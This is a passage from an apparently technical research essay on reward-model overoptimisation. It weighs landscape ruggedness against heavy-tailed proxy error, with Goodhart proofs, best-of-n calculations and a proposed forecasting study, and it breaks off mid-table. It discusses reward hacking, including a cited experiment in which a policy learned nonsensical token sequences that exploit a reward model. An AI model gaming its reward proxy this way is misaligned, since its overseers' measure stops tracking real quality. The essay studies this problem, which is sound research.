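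A landscape can also be flat because the proxy contains too little information. In *SLOPE* (2026), one agent's learned reward was almost the same in all the states plotted and gave no useful guidance. This landscape is over states rather than parameters, but the gradient norm would also be small, for the same reason that low reward variance slows training.

### The same policy can have different sharpness

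Researchers in supervised learning have long debated whether flat minima lead to better results on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged the idea in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They showed that, in networks with rectifier units, a common type, the parameters can be changed to make a minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the function the network computes.

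For example, suppose that a policy's behaviour depends only on the product of two weights, w₁w₂, and that the expected reward has slope g with respect to this product. Its slopes with respect to w₁ and w₂ are then gw₂ and gw₁. If both weights are 1, the gradient norm is about 1.4g. If they are 10 and 0.1, the product is the same, but the gradient norm is about 10g. Any given response is equally likely under both versions of the policy, so the proxy is equally accurate for both and neither is hacking more than the other. Similarly, multiplying one matrix in a language model's attention layer by ten and dividing another by ten can leave the output unchanged.

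A KL penalty does not have this problem. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that, unlike flatness, the KL divergence does not depend on the parametrisation. The problem may matter little within one training run, where the weights change gradually from a single starting point. It matters more for a forecast, which would have to compare different policies, perhaps with different architectures.

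Ackermann and colleagues' results also depended on which parameters they shifted when estimating the penalty. They normally shifted only those in the main layers of the network. Shifting all the parameters reduced the best score on the summarisation task from 58.4% to 53.6%, again with one run per setting.

One reply to Dinh and colleagues was to rescale the measure. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each parameter in proportion to its size. In the example with two weights, multiplying each slope by its weight gives a norm of 1.4g in both cases. Kwon and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness correlated better with generalisation than ordinary sharpness did. Ackermann and colleagues use the ordinary gradient norm and do not test a rescaled one.

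Later experiments weakened the case for the rescaled measures as well. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several parametrisation-independent measures on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models. In several cases, networks with sharper minima did better on data that differed from their training data. Reward models face a similar shift when optimisation leads a policy to unfamiliar responses. The experiments concerned the sharpness of a classifier's own loss, so they do not refute a link between a policy's sharpness and its proxy's errors. But they are a good reason not to assume that correcting for the parametrisation would make sharpness a reliable predictor.

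## Ruggedness or heavy-tailed error as the cause of overoptimisation

Heavy-tailed error in the proxy is a rival explanation for overoptimisation that, unlike ruggedness or sharpness, doesn't depend on how a response compares with its neighbours. A response can earn a high proxy reward because it is good or because the proxy greatly overrates it. If the largest errors are much larger than the largest differences in gold reward, most of the highest proxy rewards will be due to error.

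This explanation depends on the tail of the error distribution. An error X has a heavy tail if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, so $e^{sx}P(X>x)$ grows without limit for every s > 0. A Pareto distribution, in which P(X > x) falls as a power of x, has a heavy tail, while a normal distribution has a light one.

### High proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from proxy errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail. They treat the proxy reward R as the sum of the gold reward R* and an error X. If R has a heavy tail under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

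The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all responses with a proxy reward above t to c/t, where c is the gain we want. Each of these responses earns more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{1}{P(R>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so raising t shrinks the KL divergence towards zero while the gain remains. With an exponential tail the divergence stays constant, and with a normal tail it rises.

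For example, let P(R > t) = t⁻³ and c = 10. At a threshold of 10,000, the policy gives a probability of 0.001 to responses above the threshold, which originally had a probability of one in a trillion. Their average reward is 15,000, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. At a threshold of a million, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is 0.0003. If the proxy reward were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 would allow a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

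Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward has a light tail, its average can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is small, whether or not the error depends on the gold reward. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Despite the name, the gold reward in this construction hardly changes and doesn't collapse.

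Light-tailed, independent error is much less harmful. Suppose gold reward and error are independent and both standard normal under the starting policy. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy reweights responses by $e^{R/\beta}$, where R is the proxy reward, and this raises the average of both gold reward and error by 1/β. At β = 0.2, average gold reward rises by 5, average proxy reward rises by 10, and the KL divergence is 25. Weakening the penalty further always raises the average gold reward.

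The theorem for this case assumes light tails, but the tails must be lighter than exponential. If the error is exponential with a mean of 1, no best policy exists when β is 1 or less, because the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is infinite.

Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find the policies they construct. They think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty weight, proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with gold reward. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

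### Best-of-n with two kinds of error

The effect of the tail is easy to calculate for best-of-n sampling. If gold reward and error are again independent and standard normal, their sum, the proxy reward, has a standard deviation of √2. The highest proxy reward in 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.58. Gold reward and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of this on average, and the selected draw has an expected gold reward of 2.29.

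We now replace the normal error with a Pareto one, for which P(X > x) = x⁻³ when x is at least 1, and subtract 1.5 so that its average is zero. Its standard deviation is 0.87, less than that of the normal error. The table gives the expected rewards of the chosen response, calculated by numerical integration.

| Number of responses n | Proxy reward, normal error | Gold reward, normal error | Proxy reward, Pareto error | Gold reward, Pareto error |
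|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 12.2 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 134 | 0.04 |

With the Pareto error, gold reward peaks at about 1.2 when n is around 20, then falls back towards its starting average of zero. Gold reward makes up about half of the proxy reward at n = 10, 3% at n = 1,000 and 0.03% at n = 1,000,000.

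Two responses could both reach a high proxy reward u, before the 1.5 is subtracted, if one had average gold reward and an error of u and the other had a gold reward of 1 and an error of u − 1. The Pareto density falls as x⁻⁴, so the smaller error is more likely by a factor of only about 1 + 4/u. A very high proxy reward is therefore almost no evidence of quality, and responses with proxy reward u have an average gold reward of about 4/u. With a normal error, the factor favouring the smaller error grows exponentially with u, so a high proxy reward remains good evidence of quality.

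Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results for a model of optimisation that accepts any response with a proxy reward above a threshold. If the error X is independent of the gold reward, heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and has a tail sufficiently heavier than that of the gold reward, the average gold reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) instead tends to zero as t increases, the average gold reward grows without limit. An exponential error again falls between these two cases. If it has a mean of 1 and the gold reward is standard normal, the average gold reward rises to a limit of 1.

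### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. Two of the three sets of rewards looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests could not establish whether it was heavy in the technical sense.

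They also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses would produce the same KL divergence. These sequences were therefore no use for the kind of policy the theorem describes.

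The measurements suggest light tails, but 16,000 samples contain little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000. The measurements are also of the reward rather than its error, so a light-tailed error is likely but not certain. Strictly speaking, the rewards from such a model cannot have a heavy tail, because there are finitely many token sequences of limited length. A heavy-tailed distribution still matters in practice if it describes the rewards well over the range that optimisation reaches.

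*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the term "heavy tail" differently. It studies rewards with a fixed maximum, where a heavy tail means that many responses have rewards close to that maximum, so a tail measurement can be interpreted only if we know which definition it uses.

### Rearranging the neighbours

Neither best-of-n nor the exact optimum of KL-regularised training depends on which responses are neighbours, so leaving this information out of the tail calculations does not simplify the problem for either.

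Suppose we record every possible response's proxy reward, gold reward and probability under the starting policy, then shuffle these triples among the responses. A smooth landscape becomes extremely rugged, because neighbouring responses now have unrelated rewards. But best-of-n still draws each triple with the same probability and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so its expected gold reward is unchanged.

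For a proxy without ties, let g(q) be the average gold reward of responses at quantile q of the proxy reward, where q = 0.99 means that 99% of responses score lower. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 g(q)\,n\,q^{\,n-1}\,dq$$

As n grows, this average gives more weight to quantiles near 1. Gold reward eventually falls if g is lower at the very top than somewhat below it, as with the Pareto error. For the exact KL-regularised optimum, the expected gold reward is

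$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[R^*e^{R/\beta}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the starting policy. The KL divergence of the optimum also depends only on the distribution of R. If we knew the joint distribution of proxy and gold reward under the starting policy, no measure of ruggedness could improve a forecast for either method.

In practice, nobody knows this distribution at the top quantiles, so ruggedness could still be useful as indirect evidence about it. Ruggedness could also directly affect an optimiser that moves through the landscape in small steps, because the points neighbouring its current position determine what it finds and where it stops.

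The formula for best-of-n also shows a limit of the tail explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that compressing the proxy reward with an increasing function, which can give it a light tail, can sometimes prevent catastrophic Goodhart. This may help with KL-regularised training, but best-of-n would choose the same responses because the function preserves their ranking. With the Pareto error, gold reward would still fall from 0.9 at n = 100 to 0.37 at n = 1,000.

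### Equal tails or equal ruggedness

Two pairs of artificial proxies show what ruggedness and heavy-tailed error each do on their own. In the first pair, the responses are strings of 40 bits, all equally likely at the start. In the smooth version, gold reward is the number of 1s in the first half of the string and the error is the number of 1s in the second half. In the rugged version, we shuffle these pairs of gold reward and error among the strings. The one-step autocorrelation of the proxy is 0.95 in the smooth version and practically zero in the rugged one.

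Best-of-1,000 finds a proxy reward of about 30 in both the smooth and rugged versions, and about 15 of that is gold reward. A hill climber that always flips the best single bit reaches all 1s in the smooth version, for a gold reward of 20. In the rugged version it usually gets stuck after a few steps, with a proxy reward of about 28 and a gold reward of about 14. Ruggedness changes the result of the local search by stopping it too early, which is the opposite of overoptimisation.

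The reverse pair uses strings of 20 bits, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward. One proxy adds the normal error from the table and the other adds the Pareto error, drawn independently for each string. Both proxy landscapes have an autocorrelation close to zero and the same expected number of local optima, so these measures cannot distinguish them. Yet best-of-1,000 gives an expected gold reward of 2.29 with the normal error and 0.37 with the Pareto error.

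On the second of these landscapes, a hill climber does better because it gets stuck. It evaluates only about 50 strings before it stops, so its result is similar to that of best-of-50, with a gold reward of about 1.1. Choosing the string with the highest proxy reward from all the million or so would give a gold reward of about 0.04. A measure of ruggedness could therefore predict less overoptimisation in cases where the developer expects more.

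### Errors that depend on the gold reward

Independent error cannot explain every case of overoptimisation, however heavy its tail. For any given size of error, a response with a higher gold reward has a better chance of being chosen as the best of n, so the expected gold reward cannot fall below its starting value. The same is true of the exact KL-regularised optimum, when one exists. But one policy that Ackermann and colleagues trained with an AI judge lost almost all its accuracy. Either the judge's errors favoured worse-than-average responses, or the path that training took caused the loss.

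El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, no longer assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If gold reward and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average gold reward of responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold m is about

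$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

If a is the variance of gold reward, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, expected gold reward is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the proxy-reward threshold. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this fraction is one half, as in the best-of-n calculation. The paper considers cases where gold reward varies more than the error, so the fraction is always positive. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, expected gold reward falls by 0.25 for every unit increase in proxy reward, even though every distribution has light tails.

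Dependence between the error and the gold reward can also reverse the usual effect of the tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the gold reward is exponential with a mean of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the gold reward is small. Above a threshold m, the average gold reward is about m⁻² (0.01 at m = 10) if the density of the error falls as x⁻³, and about m⁻³ (0.001 at m = 10) if it falls as x⁻⁴. The lighter tail does more damage because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad response.

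Overoptimisation can occur even without any tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | Acceptability (gold) | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks the two common outputs but gives the rare, bad one a slightly higher reward than either. With these numbers, the expected acceptability of best-of-n is 0.74 at n = 1, rises to 0.84 at n = 4 and falls to 0.47 at n = 100. It falls because the proxy ranks a bad output highest. Neither heavy tails nor ruggedness can be responsible, since all the rewards are between 0 and 1 and the outputs have no neighbourhood structure.

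Kwa and colleagues think the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed is probably explained by dependence, because the reward models that they themselves measured seemed to have light tails. They add that Gao and colleagues' reward models, which are not public, might have had heavier tails.

### Experiments that bear on the choice

The best-of-n results from Gao and colleagues are the simplest evidence that overoptimisation doesn't need a local optimiser. Their fitted best-of-n curves turn downwards, and ruggedness among neighbouring responses cannot have directly caused this, because best-of-n doesn't move from one response to its neighbours. However, reinforcement learning followed a different curve on the same proxies, so the path of training may also have mattered.

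More recently, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the tail of the proxy reward much heavier without changing how the proxy ranks responses. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, they trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold reward. They raised the size of each proxy reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Because the ranking is unchanged, every local optimum of the proxy is still a local optimum.

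With a KL penalty and a transformed reward, gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward generally kept increasing. With the original reward, gold and proxy reward did not diverge in this way. The transformation leaves the number of local optima unchanged, so that number cannot explain the difference. But the transformation changes more than the extreme rewards. Raising rewards to the power of 8, for example, turns 0.5 into about 0.004 and 2 into 256, which also changes autocorrelation, reward variance and the gradients. Other measures of ruggedness could therefore still explain the result.

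Zhang and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises a policy more strongly for making a few responses much more probable. In one version, the best policy multiplies a response's probability by an amount proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, instead of by an exponential function of the reward. With this penalty, gold reward rose and levelled off, which fits the idea that extreme rewards cause the collapse. However, the researchers used the same penalty weight throughout, and the Rényi divergences they tested are never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so the new penalty may have worked partly because it was stronger.

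In a second experiment, the policy learned to produce token sequences that exploited a reward model directly, even when the text made no sense. With the KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail and gold reward eventually declined. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. The heavier tail came from policies trained to attack the reward model, so it does not contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in ordinary responses.

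Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared whole distributions of rewards because averages can hide differences among the highest ones. They trained a small policy against a proxy, collected new preferences on the policy's responses, trained a new proxy and repeated this for four rounds. A reward model with seven billion parameters provided the gold reward. Every 300 training steps, they rescaled the proxy and gold rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, then measured the difference between their distributions using maximum mean discrepancy.

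In every round, the discrepancy fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, and the rise was fastest in the first round. Gold reward also collapsed in the first round once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. This is consistent with growing errors among responses unlike the training data, but the statistic is a poor measure of those errors. It compares the distribution of proxy rewards with the distribution of gold rewards, without matching the two rewards for each response. If the gold rewards were symmetric around their average and the proxy exactly reversed their order, the discrepancy would be zero. The formula for best-of-n requires the joint distribution, which this comparison doesn't measure.

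Wolf and colleagues' retraining results are more informative. Even when each new proxy learned only from the latest round of preferences, the fourth-round proxy led to much less collapse than the first. Both learned from preferences on the same number of prompts, so the source of the responses seems to matter, not just the amount of data. Retraining corrects the proxy's errors on the kinds of responses the policy now produces, which should help if heavy-tailed error is the cause. It may also make the proxy smoother there, but Wolf and colleagues did not measure this.

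Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) also emphasise where errors occur. Their theoretical paper, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, studies a learned reward model and the KL-regularised policy it produces, and shows that a small average error under the starting policy does not guarantee a good final policy. For instance, if a proxy overestimates 1% of responses by 0.5 and is otherwise constant, its average error is only 0.005. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, those responses become 148 times more probable relative to the others, and their share rises from 1% to 60%.

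Their bounds on the loss of gold reward depend on β, on how well the training data cover the responses that the policy favours, and on the shape of the gold reward near its maximum. In this setting, a flatter peak means that a larger share of responses have almost the maximum reward, so the shape affects the bounds through the distribution of rewards, not by causing an optimiser to get stuck.

### Where both may act together

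Ruggedness can affect a reward model's errors before policy training begins. If the gold reward changes irregularly between similar responses, the reward model may make larger errors, as models of molecules tend to do on rough datasets. Those errors change the joint distribution that best-of-n depends on. Ruggedness could plausibly cause overoptimisation this way, but because the effect comes through the errors, measuring them among high-scoring responses would be more direct.

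The shape of the landscape also affects whether training finds an extreme error. The policy constructed in Kwa and colleagues' proof raises the probability of rare responses directly, while a policy gradient method can only reinforce responses that it samples. If a hack has a probability of one in a million and no similar response earns extra reward, a run that samples 100,000 responses will probably not find it. If the proxy also rewards each small step towards the hack, such as a slightly longer answer, training can reach the hack even if it is never sampled at the start. A smooth proxy with large errors may therefore be more dangerous for a local optimiser than a rugged one.

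Even moderate reward errors can slow training. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a policy can stall near a bad response whose proxy reward is above the starting average but below that of the best response. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for a good response, 0.9 for a bad one and 0 for all others, with starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9. With β = 0.01, the exact KL-regularised optimum would produce the good response more than 99.9% of the time. But in a policy with one parameter per response, the bad response's parameter initially rises eight times as fast as the good one's. Once the policy mostly produces the bad response, reward variance is low and further progress is slow. Measuring the tail of the error would not predict this delay, which comes from the path training takes through the return landscape.

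Extreme rewards can make the path less reliable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few of them dominate the gradient estimate and cause abrupt changes in the policy. GRPO's rescaling limits this effect. In a group of eight responses, one extreme reward becomes at most √7 (about 2.6), however large it was. But the other seven rewards all end up close to −0.38, so any difference in quality between those responses disappears from that update.

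## How to test whether reward-model landscape features forecast overoptimisation

To find out whether ruggedness forecasts overoptimisation, researchers would have to measure it in many reward models, predict how far each model could be optimised before gold reward fell, and only then train policies to check the predictions. Nobody seems to have done this, but researchers in supervised learning have run a similar test on a large scale, and their results show what can go wrong.

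### Precedents in supervised learning

A classifier's generalisation gap is the difference between its error rates on new examples and on its training examples. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures that might predict this gap, including several kinds of sharpness. They chose seven training settings, such as network depth, learning rate and batch size, and gave each setting three values. They trained an image classifier for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

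They stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01. Otherwise the networks would have had different losses, and the loss alone could have predicted the gap.

The settings were a harder problem, because a measure could score well just by tracking one of them. Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would have scored 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results. The depth-only measure scored 0.11 on this stricter version. The table gives both scores for some of the real measures.

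| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average τ with one setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, with perturbations scaled to parameter size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness, unscaled | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm (total weight along all routes through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 | −0.43 |

A score of 0.52 means that the measure identified the network with the larger gap about 76% of the time. Sharpness measures did best on average, but they sometimes failed. When only the dropout rate changed (dropout randomly switches off units during training), unscaled sharpness had a τ of −0.36, so it usually picked the wrong network.

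Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a measure should be judged by its worst result instead of its average. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, such as three layers against four. For each configuration they trained ten networks with different random seeds, which gave 100 comparisons per pair of configurations. They ignored differences in the generalisation gap that were smaller than the noise. This left only 328 of the 4,000 pairs in which network width changed, because width had so little effect on the gap.

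Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of configurations. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the effects of depth and width were much harder to predict. One flatness measure did well when depth increased from three to four but failed completely from four to five.

A measure that works in 99% of configurations fails the worst-case standard, even though a developer who knew about the exceptions could still use it. A study of reward models should therefore report average results, worst results and the settings that cause failures.

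Some measures also change when the network's performance hardly does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same type of image classifier with two optimisers at the same learning rate. The path norm started at about 100,000 with stochastic gradient descent and fell steadily as the training set grew, while with Adam it was around 0.1 and varied irregularly. The test error was similar with both. They recommend checking every new measure for this kind of fragility. Researchers could retrain a few reward models with a different optimiser or learning rate. If the new versions led to similar policies but had very different landscape features, those features would mostly reflect how the reward model was trained.

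### One observation per reward model

Each reward model should count as one observation, because the test is whether a feature of the model predicts what happens when someone optimises it. Suppose a researcher measures the feature in six reward models and records gold reward at 20 checkpoints for each. The data would have 120 rows but only six values of the feature. A correlation of 0.18 would be statistically significant at the 5% level if all 120 rows were independent, but with six observations the correlation would have to reach 0.81. Scoring more prompts makes each measurement more precise but doesn't increase the number of observations.

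Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got 90 comparisons from ten reward models. They trained the models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and optimised a policy against each one. They then treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of its policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

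These 90 pairs contain much less information than 90 separate reward models. Accuracy here is the agreement between two models, so swapping gold and proxy doesn't change it. Each policy also appears in nine pairs. If we roughly treat the sample size as ten, the 95% confidence interval for PPO runs from −0.03 to 0.90.

The ten models also differed mainly in their share of flipped labels. More flipping could lower both accuracy and policy quality, just as depth affected both the measures and the gap in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. A better collection would vary the base model, the amount and source of the preference data, the label noise and the training method independently of one another.

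### Features measured before training

Ackermann and colleagues tracked the gradient norm during training. To make a forecast, researchers would instead measure the landscape around the starting policy and record the result before the first update.

Three features seem worth testing. The first is the autocorrelation of the proxy reward along a walk through responses. Each step could cut a response at a random point and regenerate the rest with the starting policy, which keeps the text plausible. The second is the share of sharp pairs from Ackermann and colleagues' theory, counting neighbours on this walk as close. The third is the gradient norm of the expected proxy reward at the starting policy.

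With three features and three outcomes there are nine possible correlations. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result. The researchers should therefore name one main feature and one main outcome in advance, and treat the others as exploratory.

Rewards also need a common scale. Doubling every reward leaves autocorrelation unchanged but doubles the gradient norm and creates more sharp pairs. If the outcome also depends on the scale, either feature could predict it for the same trivial reason that the range of sampled values predicted target precision for Petelin and Cenikj.

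To put the reward models on a common scale, it would be better to divide each model's rewards by their standard deviation over a fixed set of responses from many different language models. Dividing by the standard deviation on the starting policy's responses to each prompt would make the reward variance 1 for every reward model and so remove one of the baselines. With the fixed set, a reward model that has a standard deviation of 2 on that set and 0.5 on the starting policy's responses to a typical prompt has a rescaled reward variance of (0.5/2)² = 0.0625, which correctly shows that it hardly distinguishes between those responses.

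The researchers should rescale the rewards before training the policies. Gao and colleagues rescaled them afterwards, which they thought was probably harmless because the Adam optimiser compensates for the scale of the loss and most of their runs had no KL penalty. But when there is a KL penalty with a fixed weight, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty.

### Peak, distance and fall

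The study needs three outcomes: the highest gold reward, the KL divergence at which it occurs, and how far gold reward falls afterwards. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' curve d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, has its peak at

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{peak}}=e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 403, with a gain of 5.0. If β rises to 0.3, the peak moves to 106 and the gain falls to 3.1. Because small differences between reward models can move the peak so far, researchers should predict the logarithm of the KL divergence at the peak.

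Some runs will end before gold reward peaks. Leaving these runs out would remove the reward models that are hardest to overoptimise. The analysis can instead record that the peak lies beyond the largest KL divergence reached, just as medical researchers record a minimum survival time for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

Measuring the peak also introduces a bias, because the best of 20 noisy checkpoints will look better than it is. To avoid this, researchers can use half of the test prompts to find the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its gold reward.

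The same KL divergence can represent different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods need separate analyses. The curves were much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Researchers could therefore measure the fall in gold reward from its peak to the point where proxy reward has risen by a further fixed amount.

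Policies also differ in how much they can improve. Wen and colleagues adjust for this by training a second policy on the gold reward, with the same settings, and dividing the proxy-trained policy's gain in gold reward by the second policy's gain. If training on the proxy raises gold reward by 1.5 and training on the gold reward raises it by 2, the score is 0.75.

### Baselines and hold-outs

A landscape feature should be judged by how much it improves a forecast that already uses accuracy, reward variance and an estimate of the error's tail. The accuracy baseline should be as strong as possible. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted policy quality better when they measured it on more responses per prompt. It was most predictive for PPO when the test pairs compared very good responses with average ones, while pairs of average and poor responses were more informative for best-of-n.

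To estimate the tail of the error distribution, researchers could collect gold rewards for a sample of the starting policy's responses and calculate the errors. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as x⁻ᵃ, the average of ln(x/u) over errors x above a high threshold u is about 1/a. A result of 0.33 would indicate the same kind of tail as the Pareto error in the earlier best-of-n calculation.

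Someone with gold rewards for many responses could also calculate the best-of-n curve directly. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold reward for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, so this curve might forecast the latter's results fairly well. It would be a demanding baseline, but a landscape feature that predicted as accurately without gold rewards would still be useful.

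The researchers would fit one forecast with the baselines alone and another that also includes the landscape feature. They could then test both on reward models not used for fitting and calculate the percentage by which adding the feature reduces the squared error.

The test should hold out whole families of reward models. Two models with the same base model and preference data probably make similar errors, so holding out models at random would make the test too easy. A forecast could then succeed just by using a model's family, as the class label allowed forecasts to do in algorithm selection. The test should also hold out starting policies, because Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between policies. It should hold out optimisers too, for example by fitting the forecast to results from PPO and testing it on RLOO.

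### How many reward models are enough?

If the true correlation is r, the number of reward models needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is about

$$n=3+k+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

where k is the number of baselines that the analysis controls for and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Without baselines, a correlation of 0.5 needs about 29 reward models and one of 0.3 needs about 85. Controlling for three baselines raises these numbers to 32 and 88, and r then refers to the correlation that remains after the baselines have explained what they can. If the baselines explain 60% of the variance, a remaining correlation of 0.3 explains only another 3.6%.

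The next table applies the formula, without baselines, to published comparisons of reward models.

| Study | Reward models | Smallest correlation it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-RewardBench | 5 | 0.96 |
| Razin and colleagues, main experiment | 6 | 0.92 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.79 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.63 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.26 |

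Only the best-of-16 study had enough reward models to detect a correlation of 0.3, and it trained no policies. The studies with five or six models could reliably detect only near-perfect correlations. They would usually have missed a moderate correlation, and would have overestimated any that reached significance.

Reward models from the same family tend to be similar, which reduces the effective sample size. With m models per family, the approximate number of independent models is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how similar members of a family are in the feature and in the unexplained part of the outcome. If both are 0.5, 96 reward models in 12 families of eight are equivalent to about 35 independent models, while 96 in 32 families of three are equivalent to 64. Adding new families is therefore much more useful than adding variants to existing ones.

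The same trade-off applies to repeated training runs. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and random seeds cause as much variation in the outcome as differences between reward models do. With one run per reward model, the observed correlation shrinks to 0.35, and the study needs about 61 models and 61 runs. With three runs per model, it needs only about 40 models but 120 runs. Because policy training takes most of the compute, it is better to train one policy for most reward models and repeat only enough runs to estimate the noise.

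### Separating ruggedness from heavy tails

Even a large study of this kind could not show whether ruggedness causes overoptimisation, because rugged reward models might also have heavier-tailed errors. A factorial experiment could separate their effects by creating proxies with every combination of smooth or rugged error and normally distributed or heavy-tailed error.

One way to do this is to start with a gold reward and add an artificial error. A language model can represent each response y as a list of numbers, so that similar responses have similar lists. The researchers then generate a random function Z of these numbers, with normally distributed values. They can make Z change slowly between similar responses or quickly, which sets the ruggedness. The error is

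$$X(y)=F^{-1}\bigl(\Phi(Z(y))\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution and F is that of the error they want. For a heavy tail, F could be a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a variance of 1. A response with Z = 1 then has an error of 0.69, while one with Z = 4 has an error of about 19. With a normal F, the errors would be 1 and 4.

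This conversion keeps the errors in the same order, so the error has the same local optima with either tail. But it makes the highest peaks steeper, so the researchers should measure ruggedness on Z instead of X. They also need to standardise Z for each prompt, so that the smooth and rugged errors have the same distribution, and check that the error is unrelated to the gold reward.

The researchers would optimise every proxy with both best-of-n and a policy gradient method. The rearrangement argument implies that, under best-of-n, gold reward should eventually fall with heavy-tailed errors and keep rising with normal ones, and that ruggedness should make no difference. If the smooth and rugged versions gave different results on average under best-of-n, the researchers would know that they had changed something besides ruggedness.

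The policy gradient results are not known in advance. The table shows how far gold reward should fall after its peak under each of three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Smooth, normal error | Rugged, normal error | Smooth, heavy-tailed error | Rugged, heavy-tailed error |
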